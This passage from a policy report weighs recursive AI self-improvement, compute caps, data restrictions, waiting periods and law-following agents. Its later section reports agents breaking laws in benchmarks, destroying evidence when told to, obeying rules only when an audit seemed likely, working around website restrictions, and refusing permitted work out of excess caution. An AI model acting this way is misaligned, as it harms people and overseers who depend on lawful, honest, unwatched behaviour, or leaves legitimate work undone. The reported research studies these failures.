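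Cunningham and colleagues multiply three effects to work out whether acceleration can sustain itself. They estimate that a 1% increase in cumulative research effort eventually raises software efficiency by about 1%. They consider the second effect, of software efficiency on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks), well measured. The third, of a more capable model on research productivity, is unknown, but each extra point on the index must raise productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

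To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was roughly zero, so productivity rose about 9% with each point. Even this estimate is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure behind it is very likely too high.

That result depends heavily on the assumed growth in software efficiency. The calculation assumes that efficiency triples every year, but another estimate cited in the same paper is a tenfold annual increase. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. If Claude had only doubled productivity, however, the gain would be about 4% per point, too low under either assumption. According to the paper, the benefit per point has also been rising,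 so an average over 18 months may understate the current strength of the loop.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work it gets from each chip on those tasks. Neither is enough by itself. People become the bottleneck if agents get more efficient but still can't do the remaining tasks. If agents instead learn to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

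Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both numbers exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of the simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

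The 49% doesn't account for every obstacle, because Tadepalli models only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training. A research compute cap would create those shortages, so the model can't show how well a cap would work. It does suggest that measuring efficiency progress inside the companies would help more than measuring anything else, since that input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself.

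Few such measurements are public. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Even estimates of how much AI now helps programmers depend partly on judgement. In a separate, simpler model of when AI will automate coding, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI now doubles programmers' speed, based on evidence that ranges from 1.04 to 4 times.

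The runaway might also be partial or temporary. AI may be very good at speeding up code that can be tested automatically, but if a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, even a perfect agent can only make it twice as fast. Progress would come in spurts, each ending when the agents ran out of easy gains. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills such as software and mathematics than across the whole economy. A law that slowed AI research might then affect medicine or manufacturing less than the slowdown in research suggests.

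### If computing grows more slowly

A data-centre moratorium would affect the growth of computing capacity more than existing capacity. Local opposition has a similar effect on a smaller scale. It ended at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In the paper's model, the horizon grows in proportion to computing power, because more chips allow both larger training runs and more of the experiments that improve software. Under OpenAI's spending projections at the time, which implied slower growth later in the decade, models would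 complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability about seven years later than if the time horizon trend simply continued.

Tadepalli notes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with 50% reliability has doubled every four to seven months. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month takes about 4.4 doublings, or 22 months at five months each. If computing power grew half as fast and progress slowed in proportion, it would take 44 months.

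This is the most pessimistic of the forecasts about what software can do without more chips, largely because the model assumes that software alone cannot drive runaway improvement. If AI agents are now improving software much faster than human researchers did between 2019 and 2025, software progress could become less dependent on computing power.

There is some evidence for a strong link between compute and progress in training methods, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that new pre-training methods improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year in the largest training runs, but only 1.5 times in small ones. If the best new methods work only at large scale, a developer with a fixed number of chips may get little use from its agents' discoveries. But companies may have found such methods because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they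 would presumably look for methods that work well without more chips, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

### When work has to wait for permission

Rules on access to data, laboratories and other people's computers mostly add time that AI can't shorten. They don't reduce a developer's own computing power. The simplest model of this delay divides a project into work that AI speeds up and waiting that it doesn't.

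Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including 20 spent waiting for people to approve things. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times faster overall. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than five times faster.

| Share of the original time spent waiting | Whole project if AI is 10 times faster | Whole project if AI is 100 times faster |
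|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times faster | 50 times faster |
| 5% | 6.9 times faster | 17 times faster |
| 20% | 3.6 times faster | 4.8 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 times faster |

A delay that hardly matters today can become important as AI improves. If a project spends 1% of its time waiting for access, AI that does the rest of the work ten times faster makes the whole project about nine times faster, but AI that does the rest a hundred times faster makes it only about fifty times faster. The 1% is illustrative, and the real share differs greatly between fields. A medical project that needs hospital records may spend nearly all its time waiting, but a frontier developer working with its own chips and data hardly waits at all, so access rules would barely slow recursive self-improvement.

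The calculation also assumes that nothing else happens during the wait, but agents can apply for several datasets at once and work on other projects while they wait. A company with 50 projects might then finish nearly as many each year as it would without the delays, even though each one takes longer. Working in parallel helps less in recursive self-improvement, where later experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones.

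Reserving some tasks for people could slow research much less than making agents wait, because a company can assign more people to those tasks. In Tadepalli's model, if a law kept a fifth of research tasks permanently human, a company could move all its researchers to those tasks, and AI could partly compensate by doing more of the rest. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, which means research output could rise to about 62 times what the same researchers would produce without AI. If that fifth were pure waiting, the limit would be five times. If the human share were 5%, the limit would be about 2,200 times. A permanent human share would eventually stop runaway growth in this model, but by then research could be so fast that the limit would hardly matter.

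## How companies and AI systems adapt to restrictions

A company that loses access to data, tools or compute will look for a substitute, and substitutes are much better in some fields than in others. A restriction can therefore change what companies research even where it barely slows them. Most estimates of how long a cap or a waiting period would delay AI research assume instead that developers continue the same work with less compute or longer waits.

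### Replacing restricted data

When a company may not take data freely, the simplest alternative is to pay for it. In 2024 the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis announced that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of about $10 million for access to its content. Most universities and start-ups can't afford a fee that large.

However, developers can only buy text that already exists. *RePro* (2025) cites forecasts that they will soon exhaust the human-written text on the web, and proposes recycling it by training a small model to rephrase web pages. The model is rewarded for quality and for staying faithful to the original. In tests on small models, this method made training two to three times as efficient in its use of human-written text.

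Developers can't simply train each model on the last one's output. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own text gradually stops matching the true distribution of the data. It cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stops further data from helping. This result seems too pessimistic for real training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, on large datasets, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. But rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary text, and artificial "textbooks" alone gave worse results in many subjects.

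*It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe that uses only synthetic data. But the models that generate such data have generally been trained on human text, so synthetic data extends a developer's existing data more than it replaces it. Some of the legal problems also remain, because a company has to copy an article before it can rephrase it, and a newcomer that generates its data with another company's model may break that company's terms.

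### Tasks a computer can check

For mathematics and code, a developer can often train a model without human-written answers, using only problems and a program that reliably checks solutions. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

This method replaces data with compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that automatic scores are often less noisy than human ratings, but that correct answers to hard problems may be rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the model needs a thousand attempts on average for each success it can learn from. A developer that uses this method to cope with strict data rules therefore becomes more vulnerable to a cap on research compute.

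The method also works less well outside mathematics and code. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared automatic checkers with reward models, which learn to predict what people would prefer. Performance in mathematics and code improved about equally with either, even when the model was trained on ordinary chat requests. Open-ended answers kept improving with a reward model but soon stopped improving with a checker. The experiments were small, at 20 to 27 chip-hours per run, and did not include long tasks for agents.

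In medicine, for example, a checker may not be enough. An agent might correctly diagnose pneumonia without asking the question that would have ruled out a blood clot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that a checker that scores only the final answer can reward a procedure that fails on the next patient. To score the procedure, developers need doctors' judgements or detailed records, and privacy law restricts the records.

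According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), training a model on synthetic text makes its writing more typical and less varied. A set of artificial interviews might therefore leave out the unusual opinions a social scientist hopes to find.

Restrictions on outside data therefore probably favour mathematics and code over medicine and social science. AI research is largely code with measurable results, so these restrictions may even push companies towards the work that drives recursive self-improvement.

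### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek's V3 model is a well-known example of engineers working around a chip restriction. The H800 chips it trained on exchanged data slowly, so DeepSeek reduced how much they needed to exchange. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek also limited each token to experts (specialised parts of the model) on at most four machines, and wrote software that let the chips calculate while data was moving. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

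These methods were clearly a response to the restriction, but it is less clear that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient overall. Amodei argued in January 2025 that the model's cost roughly fitted an existing trend. DeepSeek also published its methods, so US developers could apply them to many more chips. If software efficiency triples every year, a company with a tenth of its competitors' computing power needs about two years to close the gap, but its competitors will probably have improved just as much by then.

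A cap on research compute would put similar pressure on US developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that even if a company had to use all its compute to serve customers, its staff could keep making the models cheaper to run. The company could also stockpile training data for later. If the law instead reserved some compute for safety research, a company might pass off other work as safety research. AI Futures Project would therefore require it to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, so that its competitors would benefit from that work too.

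### When AI does the compliance work

AI can also do much of the compliance work that regulation creates. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that agents will increasingly test models, write transparency reports, watch for security incidents and correspond with regulators. Meeting a given rule would then get cheaper as AI improves, so a rule that is too expensive today might be cheap in a few years. O'Keefe and Frazier agree on this even though they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI.

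O'Keefe and Frazier suggest an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only once software can handle compliance well and cheaply. Their example is a fine for exporting, without authorisation, the weights of models that would greatly help an amateur to engineer a pathogen. The rule would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that companies could buy a tool to identify such models. The tool would have to cost at most $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the danger that such models could be developed before the tool. A malicious developer might also use the tool's scores to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

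Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects the cost of interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing documents to fall almost to nothing. He leaves out the cost of changing what a company does, which is usually the expensive part for frontier developers. When US officials proposed a reporting rule for powerful models, they estimated that it would take 333 hours of work in the first year. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports chatbots' estimates of 280 to 1,140 hours. At $150 an hour, even the highest estimate comes to about $170,000, whereas OpenAI spent an average of about $19 million a day on computing in 2024.

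Automation also saves little time when a person has to decide, as with permits for hospital records. Ohm accepts that software can't fully replace a board's review or a public consultation. The wait could even get longer if AI makes applications easier to prepare. If a committee can decide 100 a month and agents start sending 300, the backlog grows by 200 every month. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine regulators also using AI, to answer companies' questions almost instantly. That would help with routine matters, but legislators often require a human decision because they want somebody to be responsible for it.

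O'Keefe and Frazier also recognise that automation can't shorten a fixed waiting period, which matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. Developers' objections may therefore shift from reports towards delays.

### Agents designed to obey the law

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that companies will eventually need algorithms that keep AI systems compliant as conditions change, though researchers have yet to specify how these would work. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes agents designed to refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and obey the law only when doing so is advantageous.

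O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that AI agents currently have no legal duties, and proposes giving them some without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish investment funds, which regulators can fine and claimants can sue even though the funds are not legal persons. An agent could similarly have its own pool of money or computing to cover penalties.

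Building agents to follow the law would turn legal limits on companies into limits on what their agents do in research. This would matter most where nobody at the company intends a violation, as seems to have been the case in the Hugging Face incident. A reliable law-following agent would have refused to use the stolen credentials, whatever anyone at OpenAI knew. Such an agent could also refuse to write training code that was prohibited during a waiting period, whereas a regulator who reads quarterly reports could only discover the violation afterwards.

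O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors prefer the law to a developer's moral values partly because elected legislatures make the law and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. They would require tests before deployment in some high-stakes settings, and suggest AI chips that run only certified agents. They argue most strongly for requirements on AI agents used by government, because officials are immune from many lawsuits. They are undecided about what to require of private companies.

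The main practical difficulty is getting agents to comply with restrictions. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary requests that they could carry out legally or illegally under EU rules on subjects such as data protection, copyright and scientific misconduct. The best model acted legally in 55% of runs and the worst in 38%. Adding the relevant legal text made almost no difference for the one model tested this way. Current models may do better, and the test scored only an agent's first response.

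In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve newer models choose a supplier of printer toner for a simulated company. A state rule required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier charged $2,800. Across all the conditions, the models complied between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a plain command, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, obeyed every time in both cases. For some models, it might be better to state the rule and leave out the penalty.

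Training seems to make a large difference. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated chief executive told agents to destroy evidence of crimes. Most models did so in most runs, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. These results are encouraging, but they can't prove that an agent will behave the same way outside a test, and newer Claude models have since worked around restrictions on real websites. Hernandez Delgado calls the danger "performative compliance", where an agent obeys only while somebody is checking, and sees no technical reason why aligning AI with law should be easier than aligning it with values.

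Other objections would apply even to a perfectly obedient agent. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants worried that agents would enforce rarely used rules more strictly than legislators intended, and that talk of agents' duties would distract from developers' duties. Someone must also decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* argues that models need to use judgement about rules as well as obey them.

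AI agents that refuse too much could be a serious problem for research. US courts have not settled when copying articles for AI is fair use, so a cautious agent might refuse work that a judge would have allowed. Law-following agents could then slow research more than the law does, and companies would have a reason to choose agents that are less careful about the law.

### Moving abroad and competition with China

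A company can also move restricted work to another country. This is easiest for data, since a developer could copy it in Singapore, where the copyright exception covers commercial research. The EU has tried to prevent this through the preamble to its AI Act, which says that developers selling general-purpose models in Europe should respect European copyright opt-outs wherever they train. Moving frontier training is harder because it needs huge clusters and a lot of electricity. Congress could also write a limit that covered US companies' work abroad.

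The more serious worry is that limits in the United States would let China take the lead. AI Futures Project estimates the US lead at about four to eight months. An optimistic estimate is that SB 27 would cause a year's delay, which would put China ahead if its developers continued at full speed.

Proponents of a waiting period argue that slower US progress would also slow Chinese developers, who distil US models and use methods that US companies discovered, because it would leave them less to copy or steal. AI Futures Project estimates that if US developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days might delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is much less than a year.

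The argument is plausible, but the figures come from a group that wants slower development, and nobody can measure precisely how much Chinese progress depends on copying. Chinese developers could also respond by doing more original research. AI Futures Project replies that the US could speed up again if China came close to catching up, but this would require good information about China's unreleased models and a government able to act quickly. The case for slowing down is stronger if US companies use the time to improve their security, because a single theft could erase the lead. Even so, AI Futures Project thinks limits in the US alone could gain only about a year, while an agreement with China might gain years or even decades.

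### Whether the rules favour the largest companies

Compliance costs are usually harder on small firms. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the GDPR drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's app store. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used four language models to estimate that a bill on automated decisions could cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The estimate is rough, but a start-up might have to raise money to pay a sum that would be negligible for Google.

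The effect on competition in AI research depends on what a rule restricts:

| Restriction | Leading developers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter copyright rules | Have trained models and can afford licences | Must pay for data before they have revenue |
| Ban on new data centres | Keep their existing clusters | Can't build a large cluster |
| Suppliers' terms against competing models | Can use their own models | May lose access to the best research agents |
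| Research compute cap and waiting period | Have to slow down | Exempt if they spend little enough |

Rules on data and construction therefore tend to protect companies that already have data and facilities, while the limits in SB 27 would do the opposite. Strict data rules and a cap could partly offset each other, though an exemption does little for a newcomer that can't get the data or chips to use it.

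Automated compliance could help small firms most, since they can't afford large legal departments. But O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a few dominant vendors could charge high prices for compliance tools. If the best tools run on frontier models, start-ups may have to buy them from their competitors.
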